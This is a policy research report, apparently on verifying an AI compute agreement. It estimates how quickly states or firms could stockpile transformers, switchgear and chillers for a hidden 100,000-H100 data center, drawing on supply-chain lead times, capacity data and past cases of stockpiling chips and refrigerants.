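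Data centers accounted for just under 2% of US spending on electrical equipment in 2020 and could account for 40% by 2030 under the higher of Wood Mackenzie's forecasts, according to the American Public Power Association. Penrod (2026) reports in *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* that the manufacturer Hubbell's sales to data centers rose more than 80% in a year while its utility sales slowed. Trapnell writes that data centers could cause as much as two-thirds of the shortages the Johns Hopkins researchers expect.

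Materials are one limit on the response. Transformer cores are made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills roll to align its crystals so that a magnetic field passes through with little loss. Only Cleveland-Cliffs makes it in the United States. Chopra and Boucher found that the steel's price had roughly doubled since January 2020, while the price of copper, which is used for the windings, had risen about 50%. Wood Mackenzie found that US manufacturers import finished cores from Canada and Mexico to avoid the tariff on the steel itself, so a verifier estimating transformer production from steel shipments would have to count cores as well.

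A few specialized parts can delay an otherwise complete transformer. Bushings are the insulated posts that carry conductors through the wall of the tank, and a tap changer is a switch that adjusts the output voltage while the transformer is running. Few suppliers make either part. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) say in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that suppliers were quoting lead times of three to five years for bushings for tap changers from Reinhausen, a German manufacturer.

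Manufacturers have also been cautious about expanding. Chopra and Boucher explain that a new transformer factory can take decades to pay for itself, and that established makers with full order books and high margins have little reason to take the risk. Boucher told Channel Dive that some manufacturers wonder whether the data-center boom is a bubble. Those that do expand have trouble finding workers. Smart Energy International's *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* (2025) describes a US government advisory council report that found manufacturers struggled to attract and keep qualified staff, and that automation had helped little because transformer designs vary.

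Several large US transformer plants are nonetheless due to open. POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* lists a Siemens Energy factory in North Carolina and an Eaton factory in South Carolina, both due to start production in 2027, and a Hitachi Energy factory in Virginia due by 2028. Kowalski's *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (2026) adds a second Hitachi Energy plant, in Mississippi, due to start in 2029. It will build units of 10 to 160 MVA for up to 230,000 volts, which covers what the 100,000-chip site needs. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 GVA of new transformer-making capacity to open in 2026. If that figure is annual output, it would supply about 1,200 sites of 164 MVA each year.

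Forecasters disagree about whether transformer shortages will ease. Boucher and colleagues expect the US shortfall of generator step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030. Wood Mackenzie expects shortages of three-phase pad-mounted transformers to worsen over the same period as industrial demand grows. The Johns Hopkins study projects a shortfall of nearly 15% for transformers generally by 2030 if demand is high. If Wood Mackenzie is right, a stockpiler who starts around 2030 would wait less for the two or three large units and perhaps longer for the 82 small ones.

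### Is there really a shortage?

POWER magazine reports that brokers, who find and resell equipment, blame "procurement blinders" rather than a lack of factories. Dunlop (2026), a company co-founder, argues in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* that procurement is part of the problem, but he also thinks manufacturers cannot build equipment fast enough.

The brokers' claim has some merit. Fayyaz estimates that the world's large-transformer factories run at about 70% of capacity on average, which is odd when buyers wait up to five years. Shortages of parts and workers may explain some of the unused capacity, and some may belong to makers that Western utilities do not buy from. Boucher, whose firm has done the most to document the shortage, urges utilities to standardize their designs so that factories can work faster.

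Prices, however, suggest that buyers could not easily turn to idle factories. Wood Mackenzie's figures, as POWER magazine reports them, show power transformers 77% more expensive in 2025 than in 2019 and medium-voltage switchgear 50% more expensive than in 2021. An earlier Wood Mackenzie market report found that suppliers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled, and competition from idle factories should have held those margins down. But margins would also rise if buyers refused to look beyond a short list of approved makers, so prices alone cannot show whether idle capacity was available. Both the brokers' and the established makers' accounts also call for caution, since both groups have something to sell.

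The brokers' version is more worrying for a verifier. If paperwork causes much of the delay, a buyer who ignores it will wait less than the surveys suggest. A utility has good reasons to insist on approved suppliers, familiar designs and long warranties, but a stockpiler can accept a maker it has never dealt with or a secondhand unit. pv magazine reports that some developers already refurbish old equipment to use until new units arrive.

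There is a separate dispute about how many US data centers face delays. After Bloomberg published an article in April 2026 on the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts, other outlets reported that half of the US data-center capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, trace the claim to an estimate by Sightline Climate that only about 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction. They say that two large cloud companies together were already building more than that. Their own forecast for the end of 2026 had moved over the previous six months by only about 1% for cloud companies' own sites in North America and by less than 5% for sites that developers build to rent out.

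Knuhtsen and colleagues say that most of the projects being canceled had never ordered equipment. Newcomers announce huge sites with no customers, permits or deposits, while experienced builders order transformers and switchgear during planning. SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it is defending, but the argument is plausible, and the article does not deny the shortage. It says that most critical items still take more than a year to arrive and that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold the output of their main production lines three to four years ahead. The dispute is about who has to wait, and large, experienced companies mostly don't because they order before they need to.

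Published backlogs may also overstate real demand. The Next Web cites analysts who suspect that buyers book the same capacity with several suppliers and intend to cancel all but one order. If so, some buyers will get their equipment sooner than quoted. Duplicate orders would also make it harder for a verifier to tell from order books how much equipment each buyer will actually own.

### Buying a place in the queue

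Factory time is scarce, so buyers now pay separately for production slots. A slot is a manufacturer's promise to build a unit in a given period, often made before the customer has settled the details. pv magazine reports that some firms buy slots at a premium before finalizing a site. The Next Web describes utilities doing the same long before regulators or managers approve a project. Global Data Center Hub reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their power.

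Buyers with cash have an advantage in getting production slots. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that makers of on-site power systems now usually want 10 to 15% up front. Boucher, quoted by the American Public Power Association, says that manufacturers have gone back to customers with year-old orders and demanded 20% more to keep to the delivery date. Large cloud companies pay the increase because a late data center would cost them much more.

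Transformers would be a minor expense for a state. Wood Mackenzie's model gives a base price of $1.28 million, or $64,000 per MVA, for a 20 MVA step-up transformer built in the United States. At that rate, two 100 MVA units would cost about $13 million, and probably less, since large units usually cost less per MVA. A 15% deposit would be under $2 million. The 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion at roughly $30,000 each. Because production slots would cost so little compared with the computers, a government could reserve several years' worth to keep the option open.

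Slot reservations also make one of the verifier's better warning signs less useful. A customer who ordered three 80 MVA transformers and could not say where they were going would have looked strange in 2019, but in 2026 any ambitious developer could place such an order. Makers do record the buyer, approximate size and delivery period for each reservation, and a verifier with access to those records would learn about an order years before the equipment was built.

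### States that make their own

Lead times in North America and Europe are a poor guide to lead times in China. Fayyaz gives an average of about 12 months for large power transformers in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with up to 60 months in some North American cases and 48 to 60 months in Europe. China is by far the region's largest producer, and estimates commonly put its share of the world's transformer-making capacity at about 60%. Fayyaz adds that demand inside China and India limits what buyers elsewhere can get, which gives Chinese buyers an advantage.

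China's energy regulator reported that the country added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, including roughly 160 GW of large solar farms. Excluding rooftop solar, about 300 GW of new plant needed transformers to reach the grid. The hidden site's 164 MVA is about one part in 1,800 of that and would be easy to overlook, as would its unit transformers. A solar farm usually has a small step-up transformer for every few megawatts, so at 3 MVA each, the 2024 farms would have needed more than 50,000. These have a different low-voltage winding from data center transformers, but the same kind of factory makes both.

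Chinese manufacturers also sell abroad. Chinese customs data put transformer exports at about 65 billion yuan in 2025, more than a third higher than the year before. Rystad Energy reports that suppliers outside Europe now provide 42% of Europe's power-transformer imports, though not all of them are Chinese. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Chinese manufacturers are quietly relieving shortages in American data centers, that some US companies act as their brokers, and that Elon Musk's xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese firm Sieyuan. Customs agencies in both countries record these exports, but they don't record shipments within China, such as a transformer sent from a factory in Jiangsu to a warehouse in Inner Mongolia.

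Domestic production still creates records of the factory's orders, the steel mill's sales, and the rail or truck shipment of a load weighing well over 100 tons. But these companies answer to the state whose compliance is in question, so the verifier would depend on that state for the records. Imported bushings or tap changers could leave a trace abroad, but it would be weak evidence, since Chinese companies make both parts and a factory could use imported ones in any of the thousands of transformers it builds for the grid.

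Unlike China, the United States depends heavily on imported transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated, as Smart Energy International reports, that imports would supply about 80% of US power transformers and 50% of distribution transformers in 2025. A secret American purchase of power transformers would therefore probably show up in another country's export data. Monitoring based on trade records would cover American purchases much more closely than Chinese ones, which would give American but not Chinese negotiators a reason to object. This difference will narrow as the new US factories open.

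Local production does not speed up every delivery in the region. *Long Lead Equipment* (Wylie, 2026) describes slow deliveries as the real barrier to building data centers in Asia and singles out generators in Australia. Countries that import their equipment have to queue for it regardless of their location.

### What would arrive before the agreement took effect

Suppose three buyers each want one complete set of equipment for a site with 100,000 H100s, and the agreement's obligations begin 6, 12, 24 or 36 months after talks open.

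This estimate assumes a new buyer who has no reserved production slots and orders everything in North America or Europe on the first day. Based on the 2026 figures, chillers take 5 to 10 months, unit transformers 9 to 15 months and medium-voltage switchgear 12 to 18 months. Low-voltage switchboards should take about 10 months if they match Wood Mackenzie's average for switchgear. Power transformers take 18 to 30 months.

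The large firm already receives equipment every month for sites it is building. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that suppliers were fitting out about 850 MW a year for that customer in 2024 and 2025. A firm building at that pace could fill a warehouse without placing new orders by setting aside part of its deliveries. The table shows what share it would need to set aside, assuming deliveries arrive evenly.

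The state with its own factories can put its order at the front of the queue, so the 12-month Asia-Pacific average for large transformers, which includes time spent waiting for a production slot, is an upper estimate for its power transformers. The table assumes that chillers, switchgear and unit transformers take about as long as the shorter estimates for other countries. No survey confirms this for China, but its solar and data-center construction would be hard to explain if deliveries were much slower.

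| Months from first talks to entry into force | New buyer | Large firm with reserved slots | State with its own factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Some chillers | A full set, if it diverts 37% of its deliveries | Chillers and some smaller electrical equipment; power transformers only if it takes units meant for the grid |
| 12 | Chillers, most switchboards and some unit transformers | A full set, if it diverts 18% | A full set |
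| 24 | Everything except, in many cases, the power transformers | A full set, if it diverts 9% | Several sets |
| 36 | Usually a full set | A full set, if it diverts 6% | As many sets as its grid and industry can spare |

The firm's column does not show how disruptive or noticeable the diversion would be. Diverting 37% of six months' deliveries would delay several data centers, and customers, lenders and employees would notice, but diverting 6% of deliveries over three years would look like ordinary delay, because Knuhtsen and colleagues regularly find sites running months late.

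The six-month entry for the state is the least certain, because the state would need to find two or three transformers of the right voltage among those already under construction. A country that builds hundreds of substations to a few standard voltages could probably do it. If the state had to order new ones, most of the 12 months would go to design, materials and testing. The National Law Review reports that Siemens Energy's North Carolina plant will eventually make 57 large transformers a year, so three would take less than three weeks of its output.

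The new buyer's wait depends heavily on the power transformers, which smaller sites can often do without. On the figures above, the equipment for a site with 10,000 H100s would arrive within about 18 months. Twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each would also have their equipment in 18 months, up to a year sooner than one large site. But each would need its own utility connection, which buyers can't stockpile. Knuhtsen and colleagues say new grid connections now take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

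All these dates assume that lead times stay at 2026 levels. A rush of orders when talks opened would make a new buyer wait longer, as the sudden jump in lead times for pad-mounted transformers in 2025 shows. More factories would shorten the wait. If lead times for large transformers returned to the 7 to 14 months that Fayyaz gives for the years before the pandemic, a new buyer could have a complete set within about 18 months, with medium-voltage switchgear arriving last.

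START and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 40 and 51 months after signature, longer than any row in the table requires. At average 2025 lead times, a buyer with no reserved production slots who placed every order on the day of signing would have received even a generator step-up transformer before either treaty took effect. An AI agreement could take effect sooner, since governments can make one binding on signature. That would stop late buyers, but it would do little to stop a large firm or a state with its own factories, both of which could finish stockpiling within a year of the first talks.

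## How much equipment is already installed, on order or in storage

A buyer who starts too late to get new equipment might find enough existing equipment instead. The world's running data centers contain enough transformers, switchgear and cooling plant for several hundred sites like the 100,000-H100 example. There is more in half-built halls, Chinese data centers with few customers, bitcoin mines and utility warehouses. A verifier needs to count all of it to get a starting total, and no government publishes such a count.

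### Data centers in operation

The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose figures are the most widely used, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Averaged over the year, that is a load of about 55 GW.

The amount of equipment depends on capacity, the most that sites could draw, which is much larger than their average load. The engineering news site Electronics360 (2025), citing IEA statistics, estimated the world's installed capacity at 114 GW in 2025, up 17.7% in a year and up from 21.4 GW in 2005. The 2025 figure was a projection, since the article appeared that July, but it was probably close, because data centers' electricity use grew 17% that year. On these numbers, the average data center runs at slightly less than half its capacity, because operators install servers gradually, often ask for a bigger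 grid connection than they need at first, and rarely run every server at full power.

| GW | Installed at end of 2024 | Added in 2024 | Added in 2025 | Likely addition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 97 | 10 | 17 | 16 to 25 |
| United States | 45 | 5 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 12 |
| China | 22 to 24 | 2 to 3 | 5 or more | 5 or more |

Most of the figures in this table are calculated from a few published numbers. The world total of 97 GW is 114 GW minus the growth in 2025. The 2024 addition assumes that capacity grew as fast as electricity use, which the IEA puts at about 12% a year since 2017. For 2026, the low figure follows the IEA's projection of 950 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of about 14% a year. The high figure is closer to an upper limit, based on analysts cited by the IEA who think the makers of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, can supply enough for at most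 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts US data-center capacity at 6% of the country's peak electricity demand. That peak was about 745 GW in 2024, which gives 45 GW. The country's 45% share of the world's data-center electricity gives nearly the same figure. The estimate of later additions starts from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, which projects that US data-center consumption will rise 130% between 2024 and 2030, or about 15% a year. The upper figure for 2026 is Sightline Climate's 12 GW, which Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute.

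China used 25% of the world's data-center electricity in 2024, which suggests it had about 24 GW of capacity. This estimate can be checked against figures from China's industry ministry, which counts "standard racks" of 2.5 kW each. The ministry reported about 8.1 million racks in use at the end of 2023, about 9 million a year later and 10.85 million in June 2025, enough to hold 20, 22 and 27 GW of computers. Some of the last increase, nearly 5 GW in six months, may reflect a change in what the ministry counts.

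Very little of this data comes from electricity meters. The IEA models consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the world total for data centres, and the IEA had to estimate Amazon's share from its water use. In 2025 the IEA compared its estimate for 2023 with others in the literature, and the highest was three times as large.

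The method used to make an estimate matters to a verifier as much as the estimate's margin of error. Estimates based on server shipments leave out all transformers and chillers in warehouses, because no servers are attached to them.

### How much of it runs AI

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, roughly a quarter of the world's data-center capacity. The estimate uses Epoch's rule of thumb that running a chip takes 2.5 times its rated power.

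The IEA's electricity estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW of capacity. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, so they cannot have used much more than 150 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 17 or 18 GW, about 60% of the 30 GW, and Epoch AI says that large AI sites typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity. Scher and Thiergart quote a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center power served work other than AI. Based on the IEA's figure, that share was closer to two-thirds by 2025.

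Epoch AI's directory now covers 99 AI sites with 15.7 GW of computing equipment and 20.4 GW of total capacity. In September 2026, when the directory had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI computing power. If it covered roughly the same share of capacity in megawatts, the world had 40 to 50 GW of AI data centers by autumn 2026, up from 30 GW at the end of 2025. Both totals depend on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

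Around half of the world's AI capacity is therefore at sites the directory doesn't include. Nearly all of it is presumably in ordinary facilities, such as smaller sites and rented halls in general-purpose data centers. Even for listed sites, Epoch AI sometimes infers power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If it knows the type and number of chips, it calculates power from these and the power each server draws, which is more reliable but needs information that is harder to get. Company statements are a poor substitute for either method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements did not match images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. It adds that no complete public database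 of data-center locations exists.

AI computing capacity is more geographically concentrated than other computing capacity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that about 75% of high-performance AI computing was in the United States in 2025 and less than 5% was in the European Union. If the world's AI capacity is 30 GW, a 75% share would be about 22 GW.

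China's AI capacity is harder to estimate. The industry ministry reported 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second) of "intelligent computing" in June 2025. The size of the figure suggests that the ministry counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about 10<sup>15</sup> a second. If so, China had the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s, which would need 1.2 GW at 1.56 kW each. Much of the Chinese stock is less efficient than the H100, so 2 to 4 GW is more likely.

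Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing capacity of 1,475,000 H100s, and that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% as much. That makes Horinger roughly the size of the 100,000-H100 example. The IEA reports that China has registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 chips each.

### What a one percent error hides

One percent of the world's average data-center load is about 550 MW. At 1.56 kW per H100 including cooling, as in the worked example, 550 MW would run roughly 350,000 H100s, or three and a half sites of 100,000 each.

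Average load understates the problem of counting equipment. One percent of the 114 GW of installed capacity is 1.14 GW, enough to power about 730,000 H100s.

The numbers are smaller for single countries. American data centers drew about 21 GW on average in 2024, and 1% of that would run 137,000 H100s. China's drew about 12 GW, and 1% would run 76,000. To rule out one site of 100,000 H100s by comparing totals, a verifier would need to know China's data-center load to within about 1.3%. Utility billing meters are more accurate than that, but it is hard to know which meters belong to data centers and how much of the load behind each one is computing rather than the offices or factory next door.

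No published estimate is nearly this precise. The table above gives China's capacity at the end of 2024 as 22 to 24 GW, and the 2 GW gap is enough for a dozen sites. The two figures also measure different things, since the ministry's rack-based figure leaves out cooling. A verifier therefore can't find a hidden site by subtracting declared data centers from a national total. The declaration has to list individual sites and items of equipment that inspectors can check in person.

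### Orders and unfinished sites

Manufacturers' accounts show that a great deal of equipment is on order, but not how much of it is for data centers. The IEA found that order backlogs for power transformers grew at Hitachi Energy, Schneider Electric, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova. Siemens Energy reported a total backlog of €138 billion in September 2025, which includes turbines and wind farms. At about the same time, Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment mainly for data centers, reported a backlog of $9.5 billion. These figures are in money and can include transformers, pumps and service contracts, so they don't show how many units of each type of equipment are on order.

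Wait times give a better estimate of how much is on order. If deliveries are steady, the quantity on order equals annual deliveries multiplied by the average wait in years. The United States is adding around 10 GW of data centers a year. Wood Mackenzie's 2025 survey found average waits of about two and a half years for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear. At those waits, American data centers would have about 25 GW of power transformers and 8 or 9 GW of switchgear on order at any time.

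That 25 GW is more than half of what was installed in the country at the end of 2024, so a baseline declaration would be much larger if it included equipment on order. The estimate assumes that data centers wait as long as other buyers, but large cloud companies with reserved production slots probably wait less.

Equipment often sits unused again after delivery. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an AI data center in the United States takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips, and that the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. For part of that time, a site has transformers and switchgear but no computers. If the electrical equipment arrives six months before the servers start, which is a guess, worldwide additions of about 20 GW a year would mean that around 10 GW of equipment is on site but not yet in use.

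Nebius planned to have 100 MW running at its New Jersey data center by the end of 2025, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The shell of the first building went up very quickly, but fitting the power and cooling equipment took far longer. In mid-December only about 25 MW was running, and workers were still installing the second batch of chillers. An inspector visiting this legitimate site that month would have found some equipment in use, some half-connected and probably some still in crates.

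Equipment can stay in storage longer when a project stalls. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be delivered to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, because the gas pipeline that would feed its generators needs a full federal review. Until then, any transformers the developers have already bought will have to stay in storage or go to another site.

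Lists of planned projects are of little use for estimating how much equipment stalled developers own. The IEA cites a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most canceled projects had never ordered equipment. Requests to connect large loads to the Texas grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 410 GW in April 2026, though demand in the state has never exceeded about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 311 GW of those requests are for data centers nobody will build.

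### Idle data centers in China

Chinese local governments and companies rushed to build AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, and many of the centers attracted few customers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese outlets, that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported that some sites were running at 20 to 30% of capacity. According to the IEA, senior officials, including President Xi, have warned against building too much, developers have canceled many projects, and the government has planned a network to resell spare computing capacity.

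The ministry's rack counts put an upper limit on the amount of unused equipment. The total rose from about 6.5 million racks at the end of 2022 to about 9 million at the end of 2024, an increase of roughly 6 GW of computers. If 80% of that increase stood idle, the unused electrical and cooling equipment could support about 5 GW of computers, or 38 sites of 100,000 H100s. The real figure is almost certainly lower, because the press reports were about AI sites and the ministry counts racks of every kind.

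China's lower average load somewhat supports the reports. The IEA's figures imply that Chinese data centers drew about 12 GW on average in 2024. Racks for 22 GW of computers would need at least 26 GW with cooling, so the sites ran at less than half their capacity, slightly below the American rate. But the Chinese and American capacity figures come from different sources with different definitions, which could easily explain a gap of a few percentage points.

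An idle site is more useful than a warehouse full of transformers because it is already connected to the grid. It is also easier to find. The main risk is that a state declares the building, inspectors see an empty hall, and the state later moves the equipment elsewhere or installs untracked chips. Many of these halls use air cooling, so they would suit older or less dense hardware.

### Cryptocurrency mines

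Bitcoin miners run large numbers of specialized computers to earn new coins, and their sites need the same transformers and switchgear as a data center. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites in the United States. The 101 for which it had power figures could draw a combined 10.3 GW, as much as 66 copies of the example site. Researchers at the University of Cambridge put bitcoin's worldwide electricity use at 138 TWh a year in 2025, an average of about 16 GW. The IEA has generally counted cryptocurrency separately from data centers, so most of bitcoin's use is not included in the 114 GW.

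A bitcoin mine has the power equipment but little of the cooling. Its machines tolerate heat and dust, and most operators cool them with large fans. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, planned to supply the AI cloud company CoreWeave with 250 MW by the end of 2025 from several sites, including one in Denton, Texas. Satellite images from October 2025 showed several buildings at Denton without chillers, which is partly why Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss the date. The verifier should therefore watch mines for the arrival of chillers, which are among the quickest items to buy.

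Bitcoin mining in China suggests that national totals can miss equipment whose owners are hiding it. After China banned mining in 2021, Cambridge researchers, who estimate miners' locations from their internet addresses, recorded none there in July and August, then 22% of the world total in September. Some of the September addresses may have been false, but more likely many miners had kept running and disguised their location for two months. Their sites drew megawatts of power, and the government wanted them closed.

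### The resale and refurbishment market

Brokers buy transformers and switchgear from closed factories, power plants and data centers. Workshops rewind, reseal and test them for new owners. Nobody publishes the size of this trade. Customs agencies record second-hand equipment only if it crosses a border, and they often file it under the same code as new equipment.

The stock of equipment that could reach the second-hand market is large. The 21.4 GW of data centers that existed in 2005 are now more than 20 years old, and owners have closed or refitted many of them. If a quarter of that equipment had been resold in working order, it would amount to more than 5 GW, enough for about 34 sites the size of the example. Data centers use only about 1.7% of the world's electricity, and the transformers that carry the rest can also come up for sale. The IEA compares the demand of large AI data centers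 to that of aluminum smelters, so a closed smelter may still have a substation of about the right size.

Sellers keep invoices, and buyers usually want a test report. A verifier could ask the main brokers for both, but a state that owns its utilities could take transformers out of retired substations without selling anything.

### What anyone has measured

The table converts each holding into sites like the example, which draws 156 MW, and gives the basis for the estimate.

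| Holding | Rough size | Equivalent sites | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All running data centers, 2025 | 114 GW | 730 | Modelled, mostly from server shipments |
| Data centers for AI chips, end of 2025 | 30 GW | 190 | Modelled from chip sales |
| The 99 AI sites in Epoch AI's directory | 20.4 GW | 130 | Buildings observed; power modelled |
| US cryptocurrency mines, early 2024 | 10.3 GW | 66 | Compiled by a government agency for 101 known sites |
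| Power transformers on order for US data centers | 25 GW | 160 | Calculated from average waits |
| Equipment at unfinished sites worldwide | 10 GW | 64 | Calculated from an assumed six-month gap |
| Idle Chinese sites built in 2023 and 2024 | Up to 6 GW with cooling | Up to 38 | Official rack counts and press reports |
| Resale and refurbishment | Unknown | Unknown | No statistics |

These rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The 99 sites are part of the AI total, which is part of the world total, and the rack counts include the idle Chinese sites.

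Government agencies and companies measure some things, such as transformer imports, factory sales and the electricity that a few large firms buy. They mostly report trade and sales in money, which is hard to convert into MVA because prices have risen so fast since 2020. The IEA says a lack of detailed data on the design, type and volume of components hinders its analysis even of running data centers. There is no public figure for equipment in storage.

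### Reserves that utilities keep on purpose

Utilities store transformers because a failed one can take years to replace. This risk drew more attention in the United States after gunmen damaged 17 transformers at California's Metcalf substation in April 2013. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power.

Several American programs let companies share spare grid equipment. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, has run the Spare Transformer Equipment Program since 2006. Members commit to keeping a certain number of spare transformers, and to selling them to another member if terrorists destroy a substation and the president declares an emergency. Grid Assurance, a company set up by a group of utilities, stores its own transformers, circuit breakers and other slow-to-replace equipment in warehouses, and subscribers can buy from it after a disaster.

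In 2015 Congress told the Department of Energy to plan a strategic transformer reserve, but the department's 2017 report favored leaving the job to industry. In 2024, as lead times grew, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council proposed a "virtual" reserve, with the government as buyer of last resort, partly to give manufacturers the confidence to expand. China or any other large country could make an equally good case for a reserve.

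A well-run reserve can also put stored transformers into service quickly. In a 2012 test, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially designed units from St. Louis to a substation in Houston and had them running in less than a week. Ordinary power transformers take longer.

Data-center companies keep stock too. Digital Realty, one of the largest data-center landlords, has told investors about an inventory program in which it arranges standard equipment in advance and assigns it to whichever site needs it next.

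A warehouse of transformers is therefore something that responsible operators are supposed to have. The owner may also have a legitimate reason to keep its location secret, since a reserve against sabotage is less useful if saboteurs know where it is. An inspector can learn more from the mix of equipment than from the transformers alone. A grid reserve would account for power transformers and high-voltage breakers, and a utility's storm stock would account for unit transformers, but neither would account for 25 large chillers and 80 low-voltage switchboards. Those could still belong to a developer whose project is late.

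The number of units held is a weak sign of stockpiling for the largest items. The Department of Energy has estimated that the American grid contains tens of thousands of large power transformers. One spare for every hundred would come to several hundred units, while a site with 100,000 H100s needs two or three.

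## Whether buyers stock up when they see a rule coming

Utilities and data-center companies keep spare equipment for ordinary reasons, and an approaching AI agreement could give some of them another reason to do so. No one has yet seen how buyers would react to such an agreement. But governments have given buyers of chips and refrigerants months or years of warning before a limit took effect, and the Soviet army had about two years to prepare for a treaty on its tanks.

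### Chips, memory and chip-making machines

In May 2019 the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which means companies need a license to sell it American technology. Rules issued in May and August 2020 also stopped foreign factories that rely on American technology from making chips for Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the Kirin phone chips Huawei designed, stopped producing them on September 15, 2020, according to Asia Times.

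Huawei had begun buying well before this, and a Council on Foreign Relations article cites reports that it stockpiled between three months' and a year's worth of chips in 2018. CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020), which relays a Bloomberg story, describes a later round. TSMC expanded production of Huawei's base-station chip from late 2019 and delivered more than 2 million before the cutoff. The orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand for 5G, an innocent explanation they considered despite knowing the customer, the product and the quantity.

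Fortune (2021) reports that Huawei's rush to stockpile chips cut its cash flow by 61.5%, to $5.4 billion.

Outsiders underestimated how long Huawei's stockpiled phone chips would last. In September 2020 Peter Richardson of Counterpoint Research discussed a report that Huawei held about 10 million of its best phone chips, enough for half a year. A Counterpoint analysis cited by Fortune (2020) expected the stock to run out by March or April 2021. Counterpoint later found that Huawei's chips disappeared from the smartphone market only in the third quarter of 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones*, 2022). Their market share had peaked at 16% in the second quarter of 2020 (TechNode, 2022). The stock lasted about two years largely because Huawei made fewer phones, slowing production in late 2020 and selling its Honor brand.

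Chinese companies had less warning of the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. The United States restricted HBM sales to all of China on December 2, 2024, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. The plan had leaked in August, and according to a report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, this gave Huawei ample time to stock up legally.

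Chinese companies had been buying Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since early 2024, before the leak, according to an unnamed source cited in Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. The source said China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of that year. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* puts purchases in the final month at a reported 7 million Samsung chips, probably worth over $1 billion.

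Wccftech reports an estimate that Samsung shipped a total of 11.4 million HBM stacks to China and that a memory shortage now limits Huawei's output of its Ascend 910C processor. But the 910C uses eight stacks, so 11.4 million would equip about 1.4 million processors, and by the same estimate Huawei could make only 805,000 even with enough memory. Other Chinese companies may hold much of the memory, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

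Delivery dates affected Chinese purchases of AI processors and chip-making machines. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia's A800 processors for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. New American rules blocked A800 sales in October 2023, so ordering before the rules did not guarantee getting the chips.

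ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits onto silicon, sold 8% of its systems by value to China in the first quarter of 2023 and 46% in the third, as Dutch export controls took effect. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier, which it had been too busy to meet. Chinese buyers could still have placed some of those orders to beat the controls, since they knew in 2022 that Washington was pressing the Dutch government to tighten them.

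### Refrigerants before the phase-downs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases used in most air conditioners, refrigerators and chillers, are powerful greenhouse gases. The European Union adopted a regulation in April 2014 that capped their sales from January 2015, so companies had about eight months between the final text and the first limit.

Bulk imports of HFCs rose by just over 90% in 2014, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015). The quantity placed on the market, measured by warming effect, was 61% above the 2013 level. If companies stored the whole increase, the stockpile equalled about seven months of normal sales. Newcomers had an extra reason to import that year, because they would receive only small quotas once the quota system began.

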